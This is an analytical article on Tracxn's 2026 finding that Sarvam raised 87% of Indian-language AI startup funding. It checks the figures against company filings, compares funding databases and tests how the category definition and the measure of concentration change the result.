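# Sarvam's 87% Share of Indian-Language AI Funding in 2026

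## What Tracxn reported about Sarvam in October 2026

In October 2026 Tracxn, an Indian company that sells data on private businesses, published a report on startups that build AI for Indian languages. It found that Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, had raised about $345 million that year, or 87% of the $399 million raised by all the companies in the field.

Indic AI is the industry's term for software that understands or produces Indian languages, such as translation tools and the automated voices that answer calls at a bank. Tracxn counted 34 companies in the field. Some sell language technology itself, and others sell business software for which handling many languages is an advantage.

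Das (2026), in *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share*, gave the fullest public account of the report, in the newspaper Business Standard on 28 October. The main figures are these:

| | Money raised | Funding rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam, 2026 | about $345 million | 2 |
| All other companies, 2026 | $54 million | 7 |
| Whole field, 2026 | $399 million | 9 |
| All other companies, 2025 | $23 million | 9 |
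| Whole field since October 2021 | $657 million | 56 |

Das put Sarvam's total at $346 million in that article and at $345 million a day later in *Sarvam Leads Indic AI Funding with $345 Million in 2026, Tracxn Reveals* (2026), on the news site Rediff. Rounding accounts for the difference. Business Standard's *India's VC funding for startups stays flat at $10.9 billion in 2026* (2026), which also draws on Tracxn's data, gives the two rounds as $255.1 million and $90.4 million, which add up to $345.5 million. The 87% figure must come from the unrounded sum, since $345.5 million is 86.6% of $399 million, while $345 million would round to 86%.

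The same article dates the larger round to January, which looks like a mistake. Sarvam announced the deal in mid-June, and People Matters' *India AI funding nearly doubles to USD 1.6 billion in Jan-Sept 2026* (2026) cites a later Tracxn report that puts the two rounds in June and August. The month matters because Tracxn linked the funding to a US export order of 12 June that cut off access to two models from the American developer Anthropic.

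Before 2026, the field was small. It raised $258 million over 47 rounds from October 2021 through 2025, or about $5.5 million a round. Sarvam's two rounds in 2026 averaged $173 million. They made up 87% of the year's $399 million, even though the other companies raised more than twice as much as in 2025, in two fewer rounds.

### Tracxn and its data

Tracxn was founded in 2012 and has traded on India's stock exchanges since October 2022. It sells access to a database of private companies, mostly to investment firms looking for startups to back and corporations looking for firms to buy. Tracxn's *Q1 FY27 Investor Presentation* (2026), filed with the exchanges in August, reports 2,350 customer accounts.

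Private companies publish far less about themselves than listed ones do, so building a database of them takes a lot of work. Tracxn's software crawls more than a billion internet domains to find new companies, and the firm then assigns each one to a sector. It adds accounts and shareholder tables for the countries where it can get them, and describes its coverage of both in India as nearly complete. IIM Indore's *Tracxn Database Signup Process* (2026), a July 2026 user guide for students, puts the database at more than 7.3 million companies and 1.62 million funding rounds, in over 3,000 sectors. TMX, a partner firm, counts more than 57,000 entries in Tracxn's full classification.

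The 87% figure depends on which companies Tracxn included in "Indic AI", a category it defined itself. A wider or narrower list would give a different percentage from the same deals. Sarvam's own funding is fairly easy to check against what Sarvam and its investors have announced.

Tracxn also has a commercial reason to publish reports like this one. It spends little on advertising and relies on its own material to bring visitors to its site. In the August presentation, it listed more than 900 press mentions in a single quarter among its ways of winning customers. Tracxn therefore had an interest in a category that yields a striking percentage for headlines, though this is little reason to doubt the amounts.

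### Sarvam

Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded Sarvam, legally named Axonwise Pvt. Ltd., in July 2023. Mint's *Sarvam joins Skyroot to mark rare funding milestone for India’s frontier tech* reports that Raghavan was, until 2022, chief project manager and biometric architect at the authority that runs Aadhaar, India's national identity system. Kumar had co-founded AI4Bharat, a group at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras that builds open-source AI for Indian languages.

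Five months after its founding, Sarvam raised $41 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. According to NDTV Profit's *Bengaluru AI Startup Sarvam Scoops Up Rs 340 Crore In Funding*, the company planned at the time to train models for Indian languages and voice use, and to help Indian companies build models on their own data. Two other investors in that round, Peak XV Partners and Khosla Ventures, invested again in 2026.

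Sarvam trains its own models from scratch, whereas many startups adapt existing ones. *From sovereign AI to unicorn status* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the company presented two large language models at a government-backed AI summit in February 2026. One has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) and the other has 105 billion. Sarvam sells to businesses, software developers and government bodies. According to PIB, the Indian government's press office, it is also one of 12 organisations that the government has chosen to develop Indian foundation models, which are large general models that others can build products on.

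Sarvam's sales were still small when it raised the money. Mint, citing a regulatory filing by one of the investors, reported revenue of ₹45.1 crore (a little under $5 million) for the fiscal year 2026, up from ₹1.5 crore the year before. In June investors valued the company at $1.5 billion, about 300 times its latest annual revenue, which makes sense only if they expected it to grow substantially.

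### Why Indian languages need separate work

Language models learn from examples, which are scarce for most Indian languages. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article on the country's model builders, counts more than 120 languages and 19,500 dialects, with 22 languages officially recognized. More than a billion people speak Indic languages, according to the news site ThePrint, but Kanchwala (2026), in *Breaking Barriers*, puts their share of online content at less than 1%. Developers take most of their training text from the web, so languages used mainly in speech or on paper contribute very little to the finished model. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* adds that some of the languages have little written text or no consistent spelling, which leaves developers with few large, good datasets.

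Somebody therefore has to make the data, and Shaastra, a magazine from IIT Madras, describes how two companies, Karya and Megdap, do this for speech. They find freelancers through non-governmental organisations, self-help groups and district officers. The freelancers record themselves speaking in their local dialects, and transcribers turn the recordings into text. The companies then pass the material to groups that build open-source Indian datasets, including Sarvam, according to Shaastra. Speech recognisers learn from these pairs of sound and text. Much of the work has to be repeated for each new language, and it is slower and more manual than downloading English web pages.

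Speech matters a great deal here, and users' everyday speech is untidy. ThePrint mentions voice notes in Bengali, payment questions in Gujarati, and business calls in which people switch between Hindi and English. A system that handles clean Hindi and clean English separately may still fail on such a call. ThePrint also reports that newer general models have improved in languages with little data, but the gap remains, especially for speech.

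Only about 10% of Indians speak English, according to Telangana Today, and roughly 43.6% speak Hindi. A bank that offers its automated service only in Hindi therefore leaves out more than half the country. Hundreds of millions of people speak Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and several other languages, which have different scripts and grammars. Each added language requires more data to reach a smaller group of customers than the last. Organizations that must serve everybody, such as banks and state-owned companies, have the strongest reason to pay for this, and an analyst at the research firm Gartner told Mint that these clients are central to Sarvam's business.

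### How a funding round works

Startups usually raise money from investors by selling them new shares. Each such sale is a funding round, and the money raised is equity funding. Tracxn's reports normally leave out loans, which the company has to repay, and grants, for which the giver gets no shares. FinTech BizNews' *India Tech 4th Globally With $11.7 Bn In Funding* (2026) reproduces a note from Tracxn's annual report on Indian technology that limits "funding" to equity.

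Suppose a startup has 800,000 shares, all held by its founders and first backers. To raise $2 million, it issues 200,000 new shares and sells them to new investors at $10 each. The company now has a million shares, worth $10 million at that price. This is its post-money valuation, which includes the $2 million it just raised. The new investors own 20% of the company, and the stake of the founders and first backers has fallen from 100% to 80%, even though they sold no shares.

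Buyers paid only $2 million. The $10 million figure assumes that every share is worth what the last buyers paid for theirs.

Investors seldom all pay on the same day. Suppose some of them buy 150,000 of the new shares for $1.5 million in June, which is the first close, and another investor buys the remaining 50,000 for $500,000 in August. A later batch is called an extension when it adds to the amount the company first set out to raise. The founders would probably call this one round of $2 million. A database that records each batch by its date would show two rounds, of $1.5 million and $500,000. The total is the same, but the number of rounds and the average per round can change with the method.

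Sarvam's deal in June was a Series B, the funding round that follows the seed round and Series A. Business Standard's *Sovereign AI startup Sarvam raises $234 mn from HCLTech, Bessemer* reports a first close of $234 million, out of a planned $300 million, at a post-money valuation of $1.5 billion. Tracxn's figure for June is higher, at $255.1 million. HCLTech, a large Indian provider of IT services, led the round and agreed to pay ₹1,427.25 crore (about $150 million) for 10.46% of the company.

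That stake implies a valuation slightly below the published $1.5 billion. At ₹1,427.25 crore for 10.46%, the whole company would be worth about ₹13,645 crore, or $1.44 billion at the exchange rate in the announcement. The published valuation is probably higher because it already includes the $66 million that Sarvam had still to raise in the round, though rounding may also contribute.

Tracxn wrote in its October report that the field's first late-stage round was yet to come, and that such a round would show that "at least one company has cleared the threshold from building to scaling". Tracxn's help page classes Series A and Series B as early-stage and everything from Series C onward as late-stage, so a Series B counts as early-stage even at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

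## Which companies count as Indian-language AI

Tracxn sorts the 34 companies behind the 87% figure into "language as the product" and "language as a differentiator", or the product tier and the differentiator tier for short. Das names three companies in each:

| Company | Tier | What it mainly offers |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Product | Language and speech models |
| Gnani | Product | Speech recognition and automated voice agents |
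| BharatGen | Product | Publicly funded language models |
| Skit.ai | Differentiator | Automated phone agents |
| NuPlay | Differentiator | AI agents that carry out office tasks and talk to customers |
| GreyLabs | Differentiator | Automated checking of a bank's calls |

Das does not name the other 28. The article also mentions two Indian model developers, Soket and Gan AI, but does not place them in either tier. They probably belong to the product tier.

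### What separates the tiers

Tracxn's labels suggest that the difference is what customers pay for. A software developer who uses Sarvam's models to turn Tamil speech into text is buying language technology. ThePrint reports that RBL Bank, one of GreyLabs' first clients, paid for a three-month trial of software that audits calls. The bank would want its calls audited even if all its customers spoke English, though the software has to understand the languages they do speak.

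NuPlay, called Nurix until August 2026, also fits this test. Mint's *Mukesh Bansal's Nurix moves beyond voice AI to bet on workflow automation* reports that the company automated supplier sign-up and management for a large online retailer, and marketing for a global insurance company. It sells in India and the United States. When it announced the new name, Nurix AI (2026) described itself as a company that builds AI agents for complex business processes, and listed wider language support among its plans.

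Gnani is harder to classify because Tracxn puts it in the product tier, but much of its business resembles NuPlay's. According to Business Today's *Gnani.ai raises $10 million in funding from Aavishkaar Capital*, the company says it handles more than 30 million voice interactions a day for over 200 businesses, including banks and insurers. A bank that uses either company's voice agents probably wants cheaper customer service.

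Tracxn may have put Gnani in the product tier because Gnani builds its own models. Ganesh Gopalan, Gnani's co-founder, told Bera in *Wining in AI requires owning the entire software pipeline* that doing so lets the company add a new language in about a month. He expected "wrapper businesses", which build products on other companies' models, to struggle. Sarvam and BharatGen, the other two companies named in the product tier, also train their own models, so the same reason could explain their placement.

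That test stopped working for NuPlay a month after Tracxn's report, when the company introduced a family of its own models, called Axon, on 25 November. The first has 9 billion parameters and handles Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) and Spanglish (mixed Spanish and English). Odisha Diary's *NuPlay Introduces Axon Model Family, Debuts 9B Conversational SLM for Enterprise Workflows* (2026) reports that clients in India and the US already use it. What customers pay for is therefore the better test, though Gnani is a borderline case under it.

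A company's tier doesn't affect the 87%, because the $399 million includes both tiers. The distinction matters for other questions, such as which companies are more exposed to competition from global models. The share depends more on which companies qualify for the differentiator tier at all. Few companies develop language technology for India, but almost any Indian company that automates customer calls could present its languages as an advantage. ThePrint reports that many Indian AI startups make software for particular industries such as banking and insurance, so Tracxn had many candidates to accept or turn down.

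### Krutrim, Uniphore and BharatGen

Bhavish Aggarwal, founder of the ride-hailing company Ola, launched Krutrim in April 2023 with Krishnamurthy Venugopala Tenneti. *India's Top 75 AI Startups*, a list by the newsletter Signal, groups Krutrim with Sarvam and Gnani as companies that exist because Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and other languages need full support. By that description, Krutrim belongs in the product tier.

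Krutrim reorganised in late 2025, paused its chip design and moved money and staff into cloud computing, according to Business Standard's *Krutrim reports first profit, triples revenue as it pivots to AI cloud*. It now rents out computing power to more than 25 large companies, and its revenue tripled to about ₹300 crore (roughly $30 million) in fiscal year 2026. Krutrim would count as an Indian-language AI company if the list were based on the models companies have built, but probably not if it were based on what they sell today.

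It is unclear whether Tracxn counted Krutrim, which is not among the six companies Das names. Including it would make little difference to the 2026 share, because Krutrim said it was profitable and had no immediate need for outside money. It would matter more for the field's five-year total of $657 million, since Krutrim raised $50 million in equity in 2024.

Uniphore began with speech recognition in India and now sells call-centre software worldwide. International Business Times' *India's Top 10 AI Companies in 2026* (2026) puts its total funding at nearly $985 million and its valuation at $2.5 billion. The funding total is about one and a half times what Tracxn's whole category has raised since October 2021. This doesn't prove that Tracxn leaves Uniphore out of the category, because Uniphore may have raised some of the money before then.

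Tracxn's remark that the category's first late-stage round was still to come is better evidence. Uniphore has raised nearly $985 million, so it has almost certainly gone beyond Series B, the last round that Tracxn counts as early-stage, and is very probably outside the category. Its foreign sales cannot be the only reason, since NuPlay sells in the US and Gnani has customers there and in Japan. Tracxn may have judged that Indian languages are no longer an important part of what Uniphore offers. Uniphore appears to have no publicly reported funding round in 2026, so leaving it out doesn't change Sarvam's share for the year either.

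BharatGen is in the set, although it is an unusual startup. IIT Bombay set it up in December 2024 as a non-profit that joins AI laboratories at nine institutes, according to Mint's *India must build foundational AI models or risk becoming a mere consumer*. All its money comes from the government, according to its chief executive, Rishi Bal, in Anzar and Shivam's *This Isn't Day One Of AI; It Is Hour One* (2026). Its purpose is clearly Indian-language AI. Free Press Journal's *IIT Bombay Takes Homegrown AI BharatGen To The World Stage* (2026) describes language, speech and vision models that cover all 22 officially recognised languages.

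The government awarded BharatGen more than ₹988 crore ($112 million) in September 2025, mostly as access to computer chips. Mint reported in *BharatGen is India’s highest-funded AI entity after receiving $112 mn from govt* that this made it the best-funded AI organisation in the country. BharatGen is one of the 34 companies, but Tracxn's funding totals cannot include the award, because all the companies other than Sarvam raised only $23 million in 2025. If an award of the same size had come in 2026 and Tracxn had counted it, Sarvam's share would have been about 68%.

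### How the share changes with the list

Suppose that companies outside Tracxn's list raised x million dollars in 2026, and that somebody adds them to the category. Sarvam's share is then:

**share = 345 / (399 + x)**

Sarvam's share would fall to 50% if total funding were $690 million, twice what Sarvam raised. That would require x to be $291 million, more than five times what the other companies on the list raised in 2026.

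Equal AI, which makes an assistant for phone calls, is a borderline case. VCCircle's *AI call assistant startup Equal raises Series B funding* (2026) reports that the company raised $30 million in June. A call assistant for Indian users has to handle the languages they speak, so Equal could reasonably count in the differentiator tier.

Equal is probably not on Tracxn's list. The companies other than Sarvam raised $54 million in total. If Tracxn counted the $10 million and $14.7 million that Gnani and NuPlay are known to have raised, $29.3 million is left for the others, which is slightly less than Equal's round. Adding Equal would lower Sarvam's share to 80%.

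Kapture CX (2026) announced a $10 million round in July. It sells customer-service software to more than 1,000 businesses in 18 countries, and the announcement does not mention Indian languages, so the case for including it is weaker. If the list also omits it, adding both companies would lower Sarvam's share to 79%.

Sarvam would still have most of the funding if the category included more small companies. All AI companies in India raised $1.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and People Matters reports that the ten largest rounds made up 90% of it. The other rounds totaled about $160 million. Even if all of them counted as Indian-language AI, Sarvam's share would be more than 60%.

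Adding Neysa alone would make a much bigger difference, reducing Sarvam's share to 35%. Neysa, a Mumbai company that rents out computing power for AI, raised $600 million in February. It does not sell language technology, but if the category includes Krutrim for its present cloud business, Neysa belongs there too.

A narrower list raises Sarvam's share. Leaving out the differentiator tier removes NuPlay's $14.7 million and brings the share to at least 90%. Gnani's $10 million stays in, so the share cannot go above 97%.

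| Companies counted | Raised in 2026 | Sarvam's share |
|---|---|---|
| Product tier only | $355 million to $384 million | 90% to 97% |
| Tracxn's 34 companies | $399 million | 87% |
| The 34, Equal AI and Kapture CX | $439 million | 79% |
| The 34 and Neysa | $999 million | 35% |
| All Indian AI companies, January to September | $1.6 billion | 22% |

The narrow definition is useful for identifying who is developing the language technology itself and how many separate attempts investors are funding. The product tier is the one to use for judging whether India could lose most of this work if one company failed. The differentiator tier helps little with that question because some of its companies may build on models made by others.

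The government's list of 12 model developers provides another narrow definition. It includes Sarvam, Gnani, Soket, Gan AI and BharatGen, but not NuPlay, GreyLabs or Skit.ai. Its advantage is that the membership is public. However, the list is better for comparing technical projects than funding, because it also includes Makers Lab, which belongs to the large IT company Tech Mahindra and does not raise venture capital as a startup would.

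A broad definition is more useful for seeing where India's AI money goes. Tracxn's 34 companies raised about a quarter of that money in 2026, and Neysa alone raised more than all 34 combined. The 22% in the last row of the table is a fair measure of Sarvam's weight in Indian AI, but it shows little about the state of language technology because most of the other money went to companies with different aims.

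Broad categories are also hard to define precisely. The New Indian Express' *Investors are now more focused on AI start-ups* (2025) cites Tracxn data on 7,114 Indian AI startups that had raised $23 billion. The same newspaper's *India’s sovereign AI push crosses $5.5 billion in funding* (2026) summarises a Tracxn report from early 2026 that counts just over 1,700 "AI-native" companies with about $5.5 billion. Thousands of startups and $17 billion of past funding cannot have disappeared in a year, so Tracxn must have used a stricter definition the second time.

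### General models that handle Hindi

Google's Gemini supports nine Indian languages, according to Tracxn's report, and Google is training it on more than 100. If Indian-language AI means any software that understands or produces these languages, Gemini qualifies, as does any other general model with good Hindi. Customers can choose between such models and Sarvam's, so a list of Sarvam's competitors would be misleading without global companies. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, describes the Indian market as already crowded with them.

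However, they do not fit into a comparison of startup funding. Google can pay for Gemini with revenue from its other businesses, so including it might add nothing to the $399 million, however many Indians used it. OpenAI and Anthropic raise so much from investors that including them would reduce Sarvam's share to almost nothing. AI companies worldwide raised $383.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 1,100 times what Sarvam raised, and almost none of their investors were paying specifically for better Hindi or Tamil.

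A fair comparison would count only the part of each company's money that goes into Indian languages. That part is hard to isolate because one training run improves a model in many languages at once. Leaving out the global companies, as Tracxn does, is sensible for a funding table, as long as nobody takes 87% to be Sarvam's market share.

The same difficulty exists on a smaller scale within Tracxn's own list. Financial Express' *FE Leadership Awards* reports that Sarvam now offers computing infrastructure and business applications as well as models, and is moving into coding models. Sarvam's investors bought shares in the whole company, and Tracxn counts all $345 million as Indian-language funding. It presumably treats NuPlay's funding the same way, though NuPlay also automates office work for American clients. The $399 million is therefore the total raised by companies that work on Indian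 languages, which will spend only part of it on that work.

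## How much Sarvam raised, and what counts as funding

Tracxn's 87% depends on its finding that Sarvam raised about $345 million in 2026. Sarvam's own announcement and the company filings on its two share sales give about $308 million. Tracxn has the higher figure for both sales:

| | Announcement and filings | In rupees | Tracxn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | $234 million | ₹2,210 crore | $255.1 million | $21.1 million |
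| August | $74 million | ₹698 crore | $90.4 million | $16.4 million |
| Both | $308 million | ₹2,908 crore | $345.5 million | $37.5 million |

The June amount comes from Sarvam's *Announcing Series B* (2026), and Rediff gives it in rupees. For the August amount, The Free Press Journal cites a filing with the Registrar of Companies, which keeps India's company records. Some outlets round the August amount up to $75 million, which makes the total $309 million.

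Tracxn counts two rounds, though Sarvam had planned a single round of $300 million. Investors put in $74 million in August, of which $66 million completed the planned amount and only the remaining $8 million or so extended the round. Entrepreneur India's *NVIDIA Leads USD 74 Million Investment in Sarvam AI* (2026) describes the round as completed, while several other reports call the whole $74 million an extension. If Tracxn had counted a single round, the field would have had eight rounds in 2026 instead of nine.

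### Who invested

HCLTech supplied almost half of the $308 million. The amounts for each investor, as far as they are known, are these:

| Investor | Month | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| HCLTech | June | $150 million |
| Bessemer Venture Partners | June | about $50 million |
| Khosla Ventures and Peak XV Partners | June | about $34 million together |
| Nvidia | August | about $25 million |
| Glade Brook Capital | August | about $20 million |
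| Gaja Capital | August | about $10 million |
| IndiGo Ventures, individuals and family offices | August | about $18 million together |

HCLTech's payment is the best documented because the company is listed and had to disclose it. HCL Technologies' *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of the SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosures Requirements)* (2026) gives the number of shares and states that HCLTech would pay entirely in cash. HCLTech's *Corporate Announcements* (2026) lists the purchase as completed on 25 June. Bessemer's amount comes from The New Indian Express' *Sarvam secures $75 million from Nvidia, investors in latest funding tranche*, and the three largest August amounts come from Financial Express. Each of the two joint amounts in the table is the total for that sale minus the other amounts.

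Lightspeed, which led the 2023 round, probably did not invest again in June. Entrepreneur India lists it among the investors, but Business Today's *Sarvam AI becomes unicorn with $234 million funding* (2026) reports that it stayed out, and Sarvam's announcement names only Khosla and Peak XV as returning investors.

HCLTech and Nvidia are strategic investors, who expect the deal to help their own businesses as well as earn a return. HCLTech told the stock exchanges that it would use the partnership to develop language models for its clients around the world. Nvidia makes the chips Sarvam trains its models on, and Sarvam plans to spend much of the new money on computing, so some of Nvidia's $25 million may come back to it as payment for chips. The full amount still counts as equity funding because Nvidia received shares for it.

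### The $37 million difference

Sarvam sells its shares in rupees and Tracxn reports in dollars, but currency conversion does not seem to explain the difference between the amounts. HCLTech paid ₹1,427.25 crore for a $150 million investment, which implies a rate of about ₹95 to the dollar. Matching Tracxn's figures would require a rate of about ₹87 in June and ₹77 in August.

An out-of-date exchange rate does not explain this either. KPMG's *Artificial intelligence for Bharat* (2026) used the 2 February rate of ₹91.61 to the dollar, at which the two sales come to only $317 million. An old rate would also have raised both figures by about the same percentage, but Tracxn's figure is 9% higher for June and 22% higher for August. Tracxn also can't simply have assigned some of the August money to June, because that would have made its August figure too low.

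Share counts offer a better check. HCLTech bought 41,421 shares at about ₹344,570 each and received 10.46% of Sarvam, so the company had about 396,000 shares after the June sale. In August, Sarvam's board approved the sale of 20,251 new shares at the same price:

**20,251 × ₹344,570 = ₹698 crore**

The new shares bring the total to about 416,200. HCLTech holds 41,421 of them, or 9.95%, the same stake the Free Press Journal reports. The newspaper also reports a valuation of ₹14,342 crore ($1.51 billion), which matches 416,200 shares at ₹344,570 each. If Sarvam had raised another $37 million at that price, it would have issued about 10,000 more shares, and HCLTech's stake would have fallen to 9.7%.

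This makes it unlikely that Sarvam issued more shares between HCLTech's purchase and the August filing. However, the 9.95% stake probably comes from the same filing as the number of new shares, so the two figures would match even if Sarvam sold more shares afterwards. Tracxn could have included such a sale in its August entry. The June sale could also have been larger than Sarvam announced, though companies have little reason to understate how much they raise.

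Alternatively, Tracxn may have included shares bought from existing shareholders. If an early backer sold $20 million of its shares to a new investor, Sarvam would receive nothing and the number of shares would stay the same, but a database might still record the sale as part of the round. Sarvam mentioned no such purchases in its June announcement.

Tracxn might also have used estimates from before the deal. Outlook Business's *India’s Sarvam AI Eyes $350 Mn Round Backed by Nvidia, Amazon* reported during the negotiations that the round could reach $320 million to $350 million, a range that includes Tracxn's total. But Tracxn gives its two amounts to the nearest $100,000, so they look more like calculations from filings than press estimates.

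No direct evidence supports any of these explanations, so the difference remains unresolved. The lower total is safer to use because it is based on a company announcement and a filing that gives the number of shares and their price.

The choice makes little difference to Sarvam's share of the field's funding. With the lower total, and Tracxn's $54 million for the other companies, the share is:

**308 / (308 + 54) = 85%**

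Sarvam's share would be 81% even if only the June money counted. If Sarvam's full $308 million counts, its share would fall below 80% only if Tracxn had missed more than $23 million raised by the other companies, which is over two-fifths of what it found for them.

### Sarvam's funding since 2023

Several newspapers reported in August that Sarvam had raised "nearly $349 million". That figure covers the company's whole life, while Tracxn's similar figure of $345 million covers only 2026. Raj (2026), in *Sarvam AI set to raise ₹700 crore in Nvidia-led funding round*, attributes the $349 million to Entrackr, an Indian news site that had reported on the August filing. It includes $41 million from 2023, $234 million from June 2026 and $74 million from August. If Tracxn's figure is right, adding the $41 million from 2023 brings the lifetime total to at least $386 million.

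The early money is harder to divide into rounds. Peak XV wrote in *Sarvam’s Mission to Build a UPI for AI* (2023) that it co-led Sarvam's seed round, the first sale of shares to investors. Inc42's *Sarvam AI* (2026), an entry in an Indian startup database, lists a seed round of unknown size in October 2023 and another of $41 million that December. Mint describes the $41 million as a seed round and a Series A combined. If Mint is right, the $41 million may include the October money.

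Sarvam may also have raised money that it never announced. Venture Intelligence is a company that tracks Indian investment deals. Its *AI infra firm Sarvam raises $234-M from HCL Tech, Bessemer, existing investors* puts Sarvam's funding between August 2023 and August 2025 at about $54 million, $13 million more than the total in press reports. The other Indian-language companies raised a similar amount in 2026, but this is a coincidence. Venture Intelligence also lists VH Capital as an investor, alongside the three firms known from 2023.

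Small share sales often get no press coverage. Rediff cites a Tracxn entry for 2025 in which Avvanti Advisors paid Sarvam $228,000 at a valuation of $196 million. The payment is far too small to account for the $13 million, but it shows that Tracxn records small deals as well as the ones companies announce. In June 2026, investors valued Sarvam at more than seven times its 2025 valuation.

Venture Intelligence, a rival of Tracxn with wider coverage than the newspapers, had picked up the extra $13 million from earlier years. It found no unannounced money in either 2026 sale, at least when it wrote its entries, which is some evidence that Tracxn didn't either. Its *Sarvam AI raises $74-M in Series B extension led by NVIDIA* gives about $288 million for Sarvam's funding up to June 2026, which is its earlier $54 million plus the announced $234 million. It then adds $74 million for August.

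### How far databases can differ

The sources disagree about almost every part of Sarvam's funding:

| Source | Before 2026 | In 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inc42, as of mid-June | $41 million | $234 million | $275 million |
| Entrackr, as cited in the press | $41 million | $308 million | $349 million |
| Venture Intelligence | $54 million | $308 million | $362 million |
| ZoomInfo | $41 million | $350 million | $391 million |

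Inc42's total is lower mainly because it predates the August sale. The entry from ZoomInfo, a database for sales teams, is more doubtful. It lists $350 million for 2026 without naming the type of round, and no announced amount matches it. The figure is the top of the range that Outlook Business reported during the talks, so ZoomInfo may have recorded a press estimate as a finished deal.

A database can also overstate funding by counting a target as money received. *Trilegal, TT&A, Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas act on Sarvam AI $300 million Series*, an article in the legal news outlet Bar & Bench, reported the full $300 million as raised when investors had committed only $234 million. A database that entered $300 million for June and then added the August money would show $374 million for the year.

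Revenue figures differ even more. Inc42 gives Sarvam more than ₹29 crore for fiscal year 2025, while HCLTech's disclosure gives ₹1.5 crore. Venture Intelligence reports about ₹2 crore of operating income, which suggests that Inc42 included other income, such as interest on unspent money. Sarvam reported revenue of ₹45.1 crore for 2026, which is 30 times HCLTech's figure for 2025 but only about 55% more than Inc42's.

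For a company as large as Sarvam, such errors change the total by perhaps a tenth and don't change its rank. They matter more for small companies. A single missed $5 million round would be almost a tenth of all the funding Tracxn found for the other 33 companies in 2026, and more than a fifth of what it found for them in 2025.

### What equity totals leave out

Tracxn has a good reason to count only equity. Investors who buy shares risk losing their money in return for part of any future gain, so total equity funding shows how much they were willing to risk on a field. Lenders expect repayment whether or not the company grows much, and governments may give grants to companies that no investor would buy into. Including loans and grants would make the total larger but harder to interpret.

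An equity total is less useful for measuring what a company can spend, because it leaves out other financing. International Business Times lists $50 million of equity for Krutrim and another $230 million in committed financing. Together they come to $280 million, more than five times the equity alone, but the company may never draw all of the committed money.

The $345 million also excludes subsidised computing. According to PIB, Sarvam has government support worth ₹246.72 crore, part of it as access to chips it would otherwise have to rent at the market price. Tracxn's early 2026 report on Indian AI listed Sarvam's subsidised chips separately from the equity figures, The New Indian Express reported. Separating them is right for a funding table, but it means the total understates the resources behind Sarvam's models.

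Funding also excludes money from customers, which is still a small amount for Sarvam. The company lost about ₹102 crore in fiscal year 2025, according to Venture Intelligence. The ₹2,908 crore from the two share sales would cover annual losses of that size for 28 years, so investors clearly expect Sarvam to spend much faster than before. Financial Express reports that it plans to train a model with more than a trillion parameters on 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

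### Why a $255 million round is early-stage

Tracxn labels the round early-stage because it is a Series B. The letter shows roughly where a round comes in a company's series of share sales, and young companies used to raise fairly small amounts in a Series B. The label still fits Sarvam in some ways, since the company was less than three years old in June and had little revenue, but it doesn't measure how much money investors put in.

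Inc42, by contrast, classifies the same Series B as "Growth Stage" and Sarvam's 2023 rounds as "Early Stage". Its early-stage total therefore excludes Sarvam's June round, while the other database's includes it.

A few large rounds can distort a country's funding figures. Early-stage companies received 78% of India's AI funding in the first nine months of 2026, up from 53% a year earlier, according to IANS's *India AI funding nearly doubles to record $1.6 billion in Jan-Sep* (2026). This rise may not mean that investors turned to young companies in general, because People Matters, citing the same Tracxn report, gives only 21 early-stage rounds, 38% fewer than the year before, with an average of $60.2 million.

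Neysa's $600 million Series B and Sarvam's two sales made up about three-quarters of that early-stage money. The remaining 18 rounds averaged about $18 million, which is more than the $12.8 million average a year earlier but much less than the headline average.

The label also affects whether Indian-language AI reaches the milestone Tracxn set for it, a first late-stage round. Sarvam's next round could qualify if the company calls it a Series C, even if it is smaller than the June round.

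## How concentrated the funding is, compared with other markets

A company's funding share is the money it raised divided by the money its whole category raised in the same period. Sarvam's share in 2026 was 87%, but that figure alone doesn't show how the other companies divided the remaining 13%. It is also hard to compare with a market that has two or three leaders. The Herfindahl index solves both problems by taking every company into account. It is the sum of the squared shares, each written as a decimal:

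**H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²**

If one company has all the money, H is 1. If four companies have a quarter each, H is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equally funded companies that would produce the same H, which is four in the second example.

### The index for 2026

Sarvam's $345.5 million is 0.866 of the $399 million total, and squaring that share gives 0.75. The other companies would add 0.018 if one of them had raised all of the remaining $54 million, or 0.003 if seven had raised equal amounts. The index, which sums the squared shares, is therefore between 0.75 and 0.77, equivalent to about 1.3 companies with equal funding.

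The lower total for Sarvam, $308 million, gives almost the same index, 0.73 to 0.75. If Tracxn missed a $5 million round, the true index is only about 0.02 lower.

However, any field with so few deals will look concentrated. Two of the nine rounds were Sarvam's, so at most eight companies raised money. Even if all eight had raised the same amount, the index would have been 0.125.

### How the share changes with the period

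Sarvam's share was tiny in 2025, when its only recorded funding was the $228,000 from Avvanti Advisors:

| Period | Sarvam | Whole field | Sarvam's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.2 million | $23 million | 1% |
| October 2021 to December 2025 | $41 million | $258 million | 16% |
| 2026, to October | $345 million | $399 million | 87% |
| October 2021 to October 2026 | $386 million | $657 million | 59% |

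The $41 million may be too low. In its 2025 article on Tracxn's data, The New Indian Express put Sarvam's equity funding at $53.6 million, close to Venture Intelligence's estimate. With $53.6 million, Sarvam's share would be 21% before 2026 and 61% over the whole period.

Sarvam may not have led the field in funding before 2026. If Tracxn counts Krutrim, the $50 million Krutrim raised in 2024 would be 19% of the $258 million.

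The yearly share moves so much because startups raise funding only every year or two and spend it in between. Sarvam was training models throughout 2025, when its share was 1%. If it raises no funding in 2027, its share will be zero, though it will probably still have more cash than any of the others.

The concentration of American venture funding also changes quickly from year to year. Stanford (2025) calculated in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market*, a note from the data company PitchBook, that the ten largest deals made up 38.9% of US venture funding in the first nine months of 2025, the highest share in at least a decade. Stanford warns that this kind of concentration "can fluctuate rapidly".

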